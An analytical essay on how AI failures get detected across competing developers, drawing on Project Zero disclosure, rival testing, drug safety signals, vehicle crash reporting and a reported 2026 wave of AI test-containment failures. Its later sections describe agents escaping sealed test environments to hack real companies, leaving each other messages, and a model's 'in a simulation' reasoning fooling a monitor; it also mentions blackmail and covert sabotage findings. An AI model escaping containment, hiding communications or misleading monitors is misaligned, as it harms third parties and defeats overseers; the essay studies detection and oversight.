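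1. A researcher finds a flaw and privately sends the vendor a detailed technical description. The report warns that the vendor has 90 days to fix it.
2. Within about a week, Project Zero announces that it has reported a flaw. It names the vendor and the product and gives the date of the report and the deadline, but no technical details. Project Zero added this step as a trial in July 2025.
3. The vendor confirms the flaw, writes a fix and releases it.
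4. If the fix comes within 90 days, Project Zero publishes the details 30 days after the release, so that users have time to install it. If it doesn't, Project Zero publishes on day 90 anyway.

If a vendor releases a fix on day 20, the details are published on day 50. If it releases the fix on day 89, they are published on day 119. If it does nothing, they are published on day 90.

In 2018, Google's Project Zero published a significant flaw in Microsoft's Edge browser, a rival to Google's Chrome, after Microsoft missed the deadline for fixing it, according to ITPro's *Google’s Project Zero rolls out automatic 90-day disclosures*. Such cases are rare. At the start of 2020, Project Zero said vendors were fixing 97.7 percent of reported flaws within 90 days, according to Security Magazine. The figure doesn't isolate the effect of the deadline, since vendors have other reasons to hurry, including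 competition.

Vendors' main worry is that publication helps attackers, especially when users haven't yet installed a fix. Google has adjusted the policy several times with this in mind. In 2015 it became more lenient with vendors that were only slightly late (Google, 2015), and in 2021 it added the 30 days for users to install fixes (The Record, 2021).

The early announcements that began in 2025 raised the worry again. Willis replies that they contain nothing that would help an attacker find the flaw. He concedes that they may bring unwelcome attention to vendors whose flaws nobody else can help fix, but these are now a minority of the vendors Project Zero reports to. Most of the others supply components that other companies build into their products, and those companies need to know that a fix is coming.

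A rival might also suspect Google of going easier on its own products. Google responded in 2015 that Project Zero had already reported flaws in Chrome and Android and that the same deadline applied to them.

An AI developer could copy much of this, and Willis's point about suppliers applies well to AI, because many companies build products on someone else's model. But Project Zero has advantages that an AI developer would lack. Its researchers can examine a browser without anyone's permission, while AI developers control access to their most capable models. Software flaws also usually have a definite fix, whereas a tendency to sabotage work covertly may need new training, and it's hard to tell when it is gone.

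The case for secrecy also varies with the kind of AI failure. Criminals can use a new jailbreak, like a software flaw, as soon as they read about it. Covert sabotage by an agent needs no attacker, so publishing the details early helps criminals much less, and it lets other developers start checking their own models immediately. A 90-day wait would make sense for the jailbreak, but it could delay finding the full extent of the sabotage for little benefit.

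### Why a company pays to expose a rival

Google can afford a team that helps its competitors fix their products, but most companies would want something in return. Plambeck and Taylor (2015), in *Testing by Competitors in Enforcement of Product Standards*, built a mathematical model of industries where companies test their rivals' products to get those rivals excluded from the market.

Their examples mostly involve physical products. In 2002, Dutch authorities halted sales of Sony's PlayStation because a cable contained cadmium, a toxic metal, reportedly after a tip from a competitor. Sony missed out on $110 million in revenue. Whirlpool found conditions in which its competitor LG's refrigerators used energy inefficiently, and the US government then stopped LG from selling certain models under the Energy Star efficiency label.

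In the model, each company decides how much to spend on meeting a product standard and how much on testing its competitors' products. No company can be certain that its own product complies. If a competitor finds a violation, it sends the evidence to the regulator, which confirms the violation and blocks the product.

Let e be the probability that a product complies, and p the probability that someone detects a violation if there is one. The regulator then blocks the product with probability p(1 − e). If the product has an 80 percent chance of complying and the detection probability is 50 percent, the chance that it is blocked is 10 percent.

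A company gains from getting a rival's product blocked because the remaining products sell at a higher price. It can also often test the product more cheaply than the regulator can. A regulator checking one personal computer for six restricted substances might have to test about 3,000 materials for each substance, at a cost of up to $200,000. A competitor already has the equipment and trained staff, and knows from its own production where violations are likely. Once it reports a specific violation, the regulator can cheaply check only that.

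Testing by the regulator can lead competitors to test less. Suppose competitors' tests have a 60 percent chance of detecting a violation, and the regulator then starts testing enough to have a 20 percent chance on its own. A competitor's tests are now less likely to catch something that would otherwise be missed, so competitors cut back until the combined chance is 60 percent again. The regulator has spent money without improving detection. If it tests heavily enough, competitors stop testing altogether.

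Heavy testing can even make a company try less hard to comply. If the regulator concentrates on one company, its competitors think it is more likely to be out of the market, so they put more effort into getting their own products through testing. Their extra effort makes the market less attractive to the company under scrutiny, which may then spend less on compliance.

More competitors means more potential testers, so detection improves at first, but each company also has less to gain from testing. Suppose n equal companies share a fixed total capacity. In the model, blocking one of them raises the price in proportion to that company's share of capacity, 1/n, and the company that did the testing earns the higher price on its own share, also 1/n. Its gain is therefore proportional to 1/n², which is 1/4 for two companies, 1/16 for four and 1/100 for ten. The other remaining companies get the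 same higher price without paying for any tests.

Past a certain point, adding competitors makes detection worse. Plambeck and Taylor conclude that testing by competitors works best with a moderate number of companies that have strong brands and high-quality products. Companies with poor products escape testing because blocking them from the market would do little to raise their competitors' prices. Knowing that nobody will test them, they don't comply with product standards.

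### Which parts of the model fit AI

In some ways, frontier AI looks like the favourable case. A few developers with strong brands lead the market, and they already have the tools to test one another's models. OpenAI found Anthropic's models fairly straightforward to test. Under the theoretical model, four strong developers should detect more failures than forty weak ones, so the model does not support the idea that more developers always means faster detection.

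The biggest difference is that no authority reliably blocks a failing AI model from sale. A developer that exposes a rival's failure has to hope that customers will notice and leave. Plambeck and Taylor also consider a version in which the regulator removes a label from the offending product but lets it stay on sale, and companies still gain by exposing one another. AI differs even from this version, because AI products have no widely recognised safety label to lose.

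A company can win customers by exposing a failure in a rival's model only if customers care about that failure. Plambeck and Taylor find that testing by competitors works well for standards that benefit the buyer, such as safety, and badly for those that mainly protect other people, such as some environmental rules. An agent that deletes its user's files harms the buyer, so a competitor could win customers by exposing the problem, but a model that helps a terrorist harms people who never bought it. Companies may therefore have the least commercial motive to test each other's models for some of the most dangerous failures.

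Developers have even less motive to expose a rival's failures when their own models share them. The model treats each company's chance of violating the standard as independent of the others', so exposing a rival doesn't cast doubt on the company that did the testing. AI developers' failures are less independent. When Anthropic tested OpenAI's models for blackmail, Anthropic's own models turned out to do it too. A developer that publicises a shared failure invites questions about its own model. It therefore gains most by exposing failures that only the rival has, even though telling other developers matters most when the failure is shared.

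The companies in the model also compete only once, whereas real AI developers deal with each other for years, and each can answer an embarrassing report with one of its own. If there are only a few strong developers, they might tacitly agree not to expose failures in each other's models. More competitors would make that agreement harder to keep, an advantage of plurality that the model leaves out.

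The risk that government testing will displace testing by competitors is probably smaller in AI than in electronics, because AI competitors do little testing for profit. OpenAI thought government institutes could help by standardising tests and making later exchanges easier.

The published testing also doesn't follow the commercial pattern very closely. Under the commercial model, nobody would bother to test weaker competitors, but Lynch and colleagues included DeepSeek and Moonshot. Once they had built a scenario, running it on one more model took little extra work, and they were looking for warning signs rather than a larger share of the market. They also published unflattering results about Anthropic's own models. Cross-firm testing in AI currently depends more on what interests researchers and what their employers tolerate than on any hope of profit.

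### Whether rivals exaggerate

Companies have a reason to make a competitor's product look dangerous. In electronics, the law restrains them, because giving a regulator false evidence is punishable by up to five years in prison in the United States. An AI developer that exaggerates the dangers of a rival's model in a blog post runs much less risk.

Tests can also be unfair without anyone intending it. In OpenAI's jailbreak tests, the Claude models scored slightly lower than o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI's researchers read the answers and concluded that most of the gap came from mistakes by the automatic grader. It often marked answers as failures when they steered the user towards something harmless instead of bluntly refusing, and the Claude models gave more answers of this kind. OpenAI reported the problem itself, but a less scrupulous company could have published only the scores.

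Anthropic had a similar weakness because it relied heavily on Claude models to summarise and score the results. Kim and colleagues found with exam questions that AI judges tend to overrate models from their own company. Lynch and colleagues reduced this risk in 2026 by using OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as the judge, though that choice could favour OpenAI's models.

The best reply to the charge of exaggeration is that others can check the findings. Anthropic released materials from the 2025 exercise. Lynch and colleagues used an open-source tool and published the transcripts, including all 240 from the sabotage scenario. Google can read what Gemini did, rerun the scenario and publish any different result. Other developers and outside evaluators can do the same. They could easily expose a false claim about a released model, and the company that made the claim would find it harder to be taken seriously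 next time.

Repeating a test confirms that a behaviour occurs, but it doesn't correct for where the testers looked. A company can mislead people without publishing a false result by searching hard for failures in a competitor's model and only lightly in its own. Lynch and colleagues refined the sabotage scenario against a few models, especially Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They warn that other models may have looked better partly because nobody had searched as hard for a version that would make them fail. The remedy is for Google, OpenAI and others to run their own searches, including on Claude.

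Companies that test each other by agreement may have the opposite problem of being too polite, because each needs the other to relax safeguards for the tests and to agree to repeat them. Each also knows that the other is about to publish a report on its models.

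## What comparing many products reveals

Users run into failures even when no tester has decided to look for them. If several companies sell similar products and one product attracts far more complaints of a particular kind, it probably has a fault. Medicine uses comparisons like this to find harmful drugs that are already on sale.

### How a harmful drug stands out

Drug trials before approval usually involve a few thousand patients, too few to reveal a reaction that affects one patient in 20,000. Regulators therefore collect reports of suspected reactions once a drug is on the market, a practice called adverse-event reporting. In the United States, the reports go to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which codes each reaction in a standard vocabulary called MedDRA. Reports of the same reaction should then fall into the same category even if doctors describe it in different words.

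The reports don't show how many people took the drug. Forty reports of muscle breakdown would be alarming if 10,000 people took it, but much less so if ten million did. Analysts work around this by comparing the share of a drug's reports that describe the reaction with the share for similar drugs.

Suppose 40 of 1,000 reports on drug A describe muscle breakdown, against 30 of 9,000 reports on similar drugs.

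| | Muscle breakdown | Other reactions | All reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A | 40 | 960 | 1,000 |
| Similar drugs | 30 | 8,970 | 9,000 |

The reporting odds ratio divides the odds in the first row by the odds in the second:

(40 / 960) / (30 / 8,970) ≈ 12.5

Chance could produce some difference, so analysts also calculate a margin of error. If a, b, c and d are the four counts in the table, the formula in *Comparative Reporting Patterns of Rabeprazole and Other Proton Pump Inhibitors in EudraVigilance* (2026), a comparison of drugs that reduce stomach acid, is:

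95% interval = exp[ln(ratio) ± 1.96 × √(1/a + 1/b + 1/c + 1/d)]

For drug A, the interval runs from 7.7 to 20.1. Analysts commonly treat a ratio as a warning sign if the lower end of its interval is above 1.

The ratio depends partly on what else people report, so it doesn't mean that drug A's users are 12.5 times as likely to suffer muscle breakdown. If drug A also causes a harmless rash that brings in another 4,000 reports, the ratio falls to 2.4, even though just as many patients have damaged muscles.

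If no similar drug exists, the analyst can't tell whether it is high for 4 percent of drug A's reports to describe muscle breakdown. Unrelated drugs are a poor substitute because their users have different illnesses, and an illness can cause the symptom blamed on the drug. *Performance of the Self‐Controlled Case Series With Active Comparators* (2025) tested comparisons between drugs and alternative treatments, using US insurance records. The comparisons reduced false alarms about conditions such as pneumonia, which may have been the reason for the prescription. But they also missed many more real reactions, because the alternatives often appeared to raise the same risks. Suitable alternatives were especially hard to find for new products.

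### Cerivastatin

Bayer launched cerivastatin in the United States in February 1998 and withdrew it in August 2001. The drug was a statin, a type of drug that lowers cholesterol. It sometimes caused rhabdomyolysis, a breakdown of muscle that can lead to kidney failure and death. *Withdrawal of cerivastatin from the world market* (Furberg and Pitt, 2001) puts the number of deaths at 52.

Cerivastatin looked very dangerous next to the five other statins on sale. By June 2001, the FDA had received reports of 31 fatal cases among American users of cerivastatin and 42 among users of all the other statins combined. But doctors had written only 9.8 million prescriptions for cerivastatin, compared with 474 million for the others. Cerivastatin therefore had 3.16 reported deaths per million prescriptions, about 36 times the others' rate of 0.09.

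In *Potential for Conflict of Interest* (2004), Psaty, Furberg and colleagues reviewed these figures and Bayer's internal documents. They note that ratios of up to 2 or 3 in such data are hard to interpret, but that little other than the drug itself could explain ratios this large. The comparison was unusually good because prescription numbers were available and the FDA had approved a close competitor, atorvastatin, at about the same time.

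Graham and colleagues (2004) later confirmed the danger with a proper count of users. Their study, *Incidence of hospitalized rhabdomyolysis in patients treated with lipid-lowering drugs*, followed 252,460 patients through the records of 11 health plans. Cerivastatin taken without other cholesterol drugs led to 5.34 hospitalized cases of rhabdomyolysis per 10,000 patient-years, compared with 0.44 for three other statins. The estimate is rough because the whole study had only 24 cases, but a twelvefold difference is hard to dismiss.

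Bayer saw the difference long before it withdrew the drug. According to documents from a Texas lawsuit, a company committee noted in December 1999 that cerivastatin on its own was causing 2 to 6 cases per 100,000 patient-years, about ten times the figure for other statins. In March 2000, company scientists reported that it "substantially elevates risk for rhabdomyolysis compared with other statins". Another internal analysis, of reports up to May 2000, found a rate 20 times that of atorvastatin.

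Psaty and colleagues found no sign that Bayer gave this analysis to regulators, doctors or patients. In July 2000, the FDA approved a dose twice the previous maximum. Bayer withdrew the drug 20 months after the committee's comparison and 42 months after the launch.

This account comes partly from interested parties. Science News' *Dangerous Practices* reports that Psaty and colleagues had been paid expert witnesses in the litigation, and Relias Media's *Statins and the Incidence of Rhabdomyolysis* notes that Bayer published a rebuttal alongside their review. They acknowledge that trial exhibits may give an incomplete picture of what the company did. But the prescription and death figures came from FDA scientists, and Graham's study didn't rely on the exhibits.

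Competing statins made the fault visible, but they didn't ensure that anyone outside Bayer would compare the drugs. Bayer obtained the figures on other statins through the Freedom of Information Act, so a competitor could presumably have requested cerivastatin's figures and made the same comparison. The FDA already had the reports, but Congress had barred it from spending the fees it collected from drug companies on monitoring drugs already on sale. FDA scientists published their comparison of deaths in February 2002, six months after the withdrawal.

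One of cerivastatin's dangers could be detected without comparing it to other statins, so a company with no competitors could have noticed it equally well. About 100 days after the launch, Bayer knew of six American patients with muscle damage, five of whom were also taking gemfibrozil, another drug for blood fats. If 1.5 percent of cerivastatin users took gemfibrozil, the probability of finding five such patients among six by chance was about 1 in 220 million. Bayer took more than 18 months to tell doctors not to prescribe the two drugs together.

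The five alternatives also made withdrawal easier to justify. Psaty and colleagues point out that patients could have switched to another statin, so suspending sales early would have done them little harm. Withdrawing the only frontier model on the market would be a much harder decision.

### When every product shares the fault

If muscle breakdown also makes up 4 percent of the reports on drugs similar to drug A (360 of 9,000), drug A's reporting odds ratio is exactly 1, and the comparison gives no sign of a problem.

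Graham and colleagues found that three statins, atorvastatin, pravastatin and simvastatin, carried similar, low risks of rhabdomyolysis, about one hospitalized case a year for every 22,700 patients. Comparing the three drugs with each other could not reveal this shared risk. A comparison of users with non-users barely revealed it, because although no cases occurred while patients were off the drugs, the difference narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance.

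Large trials hadn't settled the matter either. Among 33,683 patients who took one of four older statins, eight developed rhabdomyolysis, compared with five of 33,623 who took a placebo. Chance could easily explain that difference. Doctors knew about the risk from individual case reports, and cerivastatin's label warned in 1998 of rare cases with other statins.

A shared AI failure would be hard to see for the same reason. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models and found that every model would attempt blackmail under enough pressure. An analyst who only compared the models' blackmail rates might conclude that the typical rate was acceptable.

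One very popular product can also distort the comparison. *Age-stratified safety signal mining of ADHD medications in pediatric populations* (2026) compared several ADHD medicines, but 51.3 percent of the reports concerned methylphenidate. If methylphenidate has many reports of some reaction, a less popular drug with the same problem can look normal. If one AI developer had half the users, smaller developers' failures could look normal in the same way.

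A sole developer could still compare a new model with the previous one, or assign users at random to two versions. Random assignment is fairer than comparing rival companies, whose customers may use their models for different work. Bayer learned a lot from a 1999 trial of its own drug at four times the highest dose then on sale. About 12 percent of patients had severe rises in an enzyme that leaks from damaged muscle.

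But different versions from one developer probably have more in common than models from different developers, so comparing them can miss more shared failures. Outsiders also can't make the comparison unless the developer tells them which version each user had. Bayer's committee decided not to publish the high-dose trial because so many patients showed signs of muscle damage. Anyone with access to reports on several companies' products can compare them without asking one company for its private results.

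### Missing, late and sudden reports

Most adverse drug reactions never reach the regulator. In 2006, Hazell and Shakir reviewed studies that had counted reactions independently and found that doctors typically failed to report 95 percent of the more serious ones in hospitals. For specific serious reactions to particular drugs, doctors still failed to report 85 percent. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* reports that only 4 percent of 674 Canadian cases of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening skin reaction, reached the national monitoring programme.

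Missing reports distort the comparison only if they are missing unevenly. If half of all the reports in the invented example disappeared evenly, drug A would have 20 of 500 and the similar drugs 15 of 4,500, and the ratio would still be 12.5. But actual reporting is uneven. *Empirical estimation of under-reporting* found that the share of expected statin reactions reported to the FDA ranged from roughly 0.01 percent to 44 percent, so a difference between two products may reflect only how readily people report.

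Late reports cause a similar problem. US law gives medical device manufacturers 30 days to report a death, injury or malfunction after they learn of it. BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns* (2025) describes a study of 4.43 million reports from 2019 to 2022. Manufacturers sent 71 percent on time and 9.1 percent after more than 180 days. About 15 percent had missing or invalid dates. The late reports included 1,004 deaths.

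Three manufacturers accounted for more than half of the late reports. Until such reports arrive, a slow company's products look safer than those of competitors that report promptly. The riskiest class of device also had the highest rate of late reports, 22.4 percent compared with 6.9 percent for the lowest-risk class, so the comparison was least reliable for the devices whose failures could do the most harm. The study couldn't determine why companies reported late.

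Publicity, by contrast, increases reports of side effects. After New Zealand patients switched to a different brand of the antidepressant venlafaxine, television stations covered possible side effects over four months. Reports rose from 6 a month before any coverage to about 79 a month, according to *The Effect of Television and Print News Stories on the Nocebo Responding*. In France, reports of rhabdomyolysis more than doubled after the problem made news in 2001, according to *Adverse Drug Reactions, Power, Harm Reduction, Regulation and the ADRe Profiles*.

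Some of those extra reports may be real cases that would otherwise have gone unreported, and others may be symptoms that people blamed on the drug because of the news. The cerivastatin comparison avoids the worst of this problem because its figures on deaths stop in June 2001, before the withdrawal made headlines. Bayer's own comparison is even older.

### Crashes of automated vehicles

Automated vehicles resemble AI models more closely than drugs do, because several companies sell competing software that acts in the world and changes often. In 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, ordered companies to report crashes involving this software. The order covers automated driving systems, which can do all the driving in at least some conditions, and driver assistance that steers and controls speed while a person supervises.

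Under NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), a company must report a crash if the software was on at any point from 30 seconds before the crash until the crash ended. The report is due within five days of the company learning of the crash if somebody died or went to hospital, an air bag inflated, or a vehicle hit a pedestrian, cyclist or other person outside a car. For automated driving systems, the five-day rule also applies if a vehicle needed towing. Companies report less serious crashes of these systems monthly, generally if the damage is likely to exceed $1,000. Companies that don't comply can face penalties of up to $27,874 a day for each violation.

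The order sets a common definition of a crash and legally requires companies to report crashes, but it doesn't require them to disclose how many vehicles they operate or how far those vehicles travel. Suppose company A reports 60 crashes and its vehicles drove 60 million miles, while company B reports 20 and its vehicles drove 5 million. Company B would look safer on the public list because it has a third as many crashes, even though it has four times as many per mile.

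Companies also differ in how many crashes they learn about. Some vehicles immediately send the manufacturer detailed data, but with others, the manufacturer may learn of a crash only if the owner calls. Suppose two companies' fleets each have 100 reportable crashes over the same distance. One company detects all 100 automatically, and the other hears about 40 from customers. The company with the better equipment would appear two and a half times as dangerous. NHTSA warns about both problems on the web page where it publishes the data, *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*.

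AI developers differ in the same way. Anthropic found its three containment failures of 2026 when it reviewed its past security tests. A developer that never did such a review would have had nothing to report. If the public ranks developers by how many failures they report, it will penalise those with the best monitoring and discourage the others from improving theirs.

### What AI would need

Comparing products is more useful for harms that also happen without AI than for failures that are alarming on their own. Some people who use a chatbot will have a mental health crisis whatever the chatbot does, and some files will go missing from any large computer system. An investigator might see that a model was responsible only if its users had these problems unusually often. But if an agent breaks into another company's systems, that is reason enough to investigate, however often rival agents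 do the same.

A reporting odds ratio for AI would require shared incident categories and a way to attribute each incident to a model. A true incident rate would also require usage counts.

AI has no equivalent of MedDRA. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, write that public reporting will be unreliable because no standards exist for AI incidents. Developers would also need a common way to count near misses and recurring failures. If one developer files 500 reports for 500 similar episodes and another files one report for all of its episodes, the ratio will be meaningless.

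Public incident databases are still far from supporting good comparisons between products. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs an incident monitor that uses AI to write its entries from news articles. One entry, *AI Security Testing Failures Lead to Unauthorized System Access*, combines failures of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta models. It lists the industry as digital security, but its only harm category is "Human or fundamental rights", an odd label for models breaking into companies' computers. It gives no model versions or usage counts. Because the monitor relies on news coverage, it probably also over-represents well-known companies.

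AI incidents can also be hard to find in older databases. Only 215 of the 5.1 million US medical device reports from 2015 to 2019 came under the product codes for standalone medical software, according to *Tracking the Presence of Software as a Medical Device*. Those codes leave out software built into other devices, so an analyst relying on them would miss many software failures. In 2026, the FDA announced that it was merging its databases for drugs, vaccines, devices and other products into one system. That should make reports more consistent, but the system covers only products the FDA regulates.

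Developers could easily count usage of their own services, but they would have to agree on a unit. An agent that works unattended for eight hours has many more chances to do harm than a chatbot that answers one question, so counting only users would make agents look worse than they are. Counting hours of unattended work or actions taken would be closer to measuring a vehicle's mileage.

Attributing a failure to a model is harder. A user who complains about a product may not know which company's model it runs on, and the product's maker may have changed models since the incident. Crash reports usually name the vehicle's make, model and year, but NHTSA lets companies ask to keep the software version confidential. A similar exemption in AI would stop the public from connecting a failure with a particular AI model.

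Models with downloadable weights add another problem, because anyone can run them on their own computers and the original developer may never hear about an incident. Matias and Zhang propose collecting reports from the whole chain of companies that deploy a model, standardizing report formats, making reporting cheaper, and setting rules on conflicts of interest. They wrote in response to New York's RAISE Act, which sets reporting duties for the largest developers. Their proposals would help classify and attribute incidents, but their main recommendations don't include usage counts. If New York adopted them all, it could still have NHTSA's problem of comparing companies without knowing how much people use their products.

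Even a good reporting system may take longer to detect a failure than a model stays in use. Bayer's comparison with atorvastatin drew on more than seven months of reports, and a developer may replace a model sooner than that. AI products do have the advantage of gaining users quickly. Muse, an agent system that Meta released in September 2026, soon had more than four million users. A failure affecting one user in 20,000 would affect about 200 of them. If 95 percent of those cases went unreported, as serious drug reactions often do, there would be ten reports, and an analyst would have to recognise that all ten described the same failure.

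## Whether one developer's disclosure sets the others searching

A developer that hears about a rival's failure doesn't have to find a pattern in scattered complaints. The fourth premise is that it will respond by searching its own models and records.

The summer of 2026 was close to a natural experiment. OpenAI admitted to a dangerous failure on a known date, and within two months the public learned of similar failures at Anthropic, Meta and Google. The companies gave enough dates to show roughly who learned what from whom.

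### The intrusion at Hugging Face

The victim, Hugging Face, was the first to report publicly, on 16 July, that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its internal systems (*Security incident disclosure*, 2026). It had detected the intrusion earlier that week but didn't know whose model was behind it.

The intruders were agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability. They had got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet and began breaking into Hugging Face on 11 July, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). On 19 July, OpenAI's security monitoring flagged unusual activity involving credentials on its own network. Investigators traced the activity to the agents and a day later connected it to the intrusion at Hugging Face. OpenAI told Hugging Face and the public on 21 July.

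This investigation began with OpenAI's own alert, not with Hugging Face's report three days earlier. The report probably made the connection easier to see, though, because a description of the attack was already public.

OpenAI could have caught the problem much sooner. Since 12 May, agents had been leaving one another messages in a shared store of software packages. In late May, an internal team noticed the messages and saw agents using the internet without permission. In early July, the agents' heavy activity knocked the store offline. Security staff rebuilt it and closed one of the routes the agents had been using, but the people leading that response didn't know about the messages or understand what they meant. Testing resumed, and by 8 July the agents were online again. OpenAI publicly admitted the problem seven or eight weeks after the internal team first noticed it.

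Hugging Face's investigation benefited from plurality in a way that the five premises don't mention. The company first tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the intruder with leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the logs were full of attack commands. It then ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, on its own computers, and finished in hours work that would usually take days. If the only frontier developer had offered a single model with strict safeguards, Hugging Face would have needed that developer's help to investigate an attack by that developer's agents.

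### Anthropic checks its own tests

Anthropic began reviewing its past security tests on 23 July, citing OpenAI's admission. It looked for cases where Claude had reached the internet from a test environment that should have been sealed. Staff found suspicious transcripts on the first day and stopped all security testing. By the next day, they had searched 141,006 runs and identified the three containment failures that Anthropic disclosed on 30 July.

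Anthropic was looking for the symptom OpenAI had reported, but it found a different cause. OpenAI's agents had escaped by exploiting a previously unknown software flaw, while Claude had used an internet connection that someone had left open by mistake. A warning can therefore help a developer with a different fault, as long as both faults leave similar traces.

The quick search missed a fourth incident, which Anthropic disclosed in September. It dated from January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. In July the company had relied on an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts, and the agent overlooked a set of tests that also had internet access. Staff found them in August while gathering transcripts for METR, the outside evaluator. The fourth incident happened during a different exercise from the other three, but the model got out by the same route as in one of them, according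 to Infosecurity Magazine.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, roughly 3,400 times as many as in July. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. OpenAI's disclosure had led Anthropic to three of the four within three days, but Anthropic found the last one several weeks later, by chance.

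### How the warning spread

All four of Anthropic's incidents took place in test environments built by Irregular, which also tests models for OpenAI, Meta and Google. Anthropic told Irregular about the first three on 27 July. Irregular disabled the affected test and went through its logs. On 29 July, it told OpenAI that one of OpenAI's models had also reached the internet during a test and broken into a real website. OpenAI published this on 4 August.

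Meta's case became public a day later. Reuters reported in *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) that one of Meta's models had hacked another company after Irregular mistakenly gave the model internet access. Irregular told Reuters this was the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had disclosed. Meta confirmed the incident only after The Information reported it, and promised a "full retrospective", according to Osmonbekov's *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026).

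Google's Gemini had entered three companies' systems in May, also during a test run by Irregular. Google knew by July but didn't publish what had happened, and the public found out on 18 September, according to a running chronology by the programmer Simon Willison (2026).

The table lists the dates, and its last two columns show how long each failure went undiscovered and how long it then took to become public.

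| Failure | Occurred | Discovered | Made public | Before discovery | Before publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face | From 11 July | Hugging Face, week of 13 July; OpenAI, 19 July | 16 July (intrusion); 21 July (OpenAI's role) | 8 days for OpenAI | 2 days for OpenAI |
| Anthropic, first three incidents | Earliest in April | Anthropic, 24 July | 30 July | Up to about 3 months | 6 days |
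| Anthropic, fourth incident | January | Anthropic, August | 9 September | About 7 months | 1 to 6 weeks |
| OpenAI model in Irregular's test | No date given | Irregular, which told OpenAI on 29 July | 4 August | Unknown | 6 days after OpenAI heard |
| Meta model in Irregular's test | No date given | No date given | 5 August | Unknown | Unknown |
| Google model in Irregular's test | May | Google knew in July | 18 September | 1 to 3 months | 7 to 11 weeks |

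Models had been reaching the internet from Irregular's tests since January at the latest, but nobody noticed for about six months, until Anthropic's review in late July. After Anthropic identified the problem on 24 July, the other three developers known to be affected all found out by 5 August, at most 12 days later. Communication made full discovery much faster than in the earlier illustration, where four developers search at the same rate and share nothing, and the last three need another 18 months on average after the first discovery.

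It may not have reached everyone. Irregular traced the disclosures to one test scenario, in which an invented company had the same name as a real web domain. But Anthropic had described three incidents in three different scenarios. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* reports that Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, objected that several incidents with the same cause are still several incidents, and criticised Irregular for giving no dates.

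Irregular declined to tell reporters whether the problem had affected any other clients, according to The Record's *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*. Irregular later wrote, in August, that it had held back its account until all the relevant customers had commented publicly. Google confirmed its own cases a month after that. Either Irregular thought Google's cases were a separate matter, or its list of relevant customers was incomplete. The 12 days are therefore the time it took to reach the developers we know about.

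### Why nobody had noticed

Only six of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic checked in July involved a break-in. A reviewer who read 1,000 of those transcripts at random would have had a 4 percent chance of seeing any of the six, and reading 10,000 would have raised the chance to about 36 percent. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that before July the company generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts from security tests, after the tests had finished.

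Irregular had the same difficulty. It reported that the incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. Ordinary security software flags signs of an attack, but the models in these tests were supposed to attack, so almost every transcript looked suspicious. A reviewer could recognise a real break-in only by knowing which computers belonged to the exercise.

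AI reviewers can also be misled by what they read. Anthropic later tested several of its new monitoring systems on the transcripts. One that read the models' written reasoning missed the most worrying incident, in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public repository. The model had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, and the monitor treated this as true. A separate system that blocks dangerous actions while a test is running reliably caught the behaviour.

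These difficulties don't fully excuse the companies. Katie Moussouris, founder of the security company Luta Security, told Osmonbekov she was surprised they hadn't been watching the tests in real time. Once Anthropic decided to search all the runs, it found three incidents in only about a day. It could have searched at any time since April, but until OpenAI's admission it had no particular reason to think a search was worthwhile.

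### The shared tester

The evidence from July partly supports the fourth premise. OpenAI's public admission led directly to Anthropic's search, as Anthropic said. But OpenAI learned of its own case at Irregular on 29 July, the day before Anthropic published anything. Google knew in July, so it probably also heard before Anthropic published. Both seem to have been warned privately by a company that worked for all three developers, rather than prompted to check by a rival's disclosure.

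Irregular had also caused the problem. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) describes how much the leading developers had come to trust this one start-up. Although the industry was plural, its four developers shared a single point of weakness for this type of failure. If each had built its own security tests, one mistake with an internet connection would have affected only one of them.

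Those 12 days are a poor guide to how fast warnings usually travel between rivals, because Irregular already knew which customers had used its tests, held many of the logs, and could describe the fault exactly. A developer that has only read a competitor's blog post has none of these advantages. OpenAI's admission also didn't reach every tester in time. Four days after it, the UK's AI Security Institute began a test with internet access deliberately switched on, and models again took action against real targets.

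### What a single developer would have found

If one developer had built all the models and sent them all to Irregular, Hugging Face would still have detected the intrusion and reported it on 16 July, because neither step depended on a rival developer. The developer's own security alert would still have come on 19 July.

If the company had then searched as widely as Anthropic did, it could have been faster than the real industry. Anthropic found its first three incidents three days after hearing of OpenAI's failure. A sole developer that connected its agents to Hugging Face on 20 July and took the same three days would have found the open internet connections on 23 July, and full discovery would have come the same day. The plural industry made its first discovery one day later, on 24 July, and may not have reached full discovery until 5 August, 13 days later than the sole developer.

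But OpenAI's behaviour is a reason to doubt that it would have searched so widely. OpenAI had a strong motive to look for other containment failures, and it says that by 28 July its review had found a small number of cases in which models had used exposed credentials on other companies' services. Yet it heard about the break-in during Irregular's test from Irregular, ten days after its own alert, and Irregular had checked its logs because of Anthropic. OpenAI's staff were busy with a serious intrusion, while Anthropic's staff could ask more generally whether any of their tests that were meant to be sealed had been open.

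This is an advantage of having a second developer. A single company with the combined staff of four developers could assign a separate team to ask the same question, but only if someone thought of it while everyone was focused on Hugging Face. Otherwise, the open connections, which had gone unnoticed since January, might have remained unnoticed for weeks or months longer.

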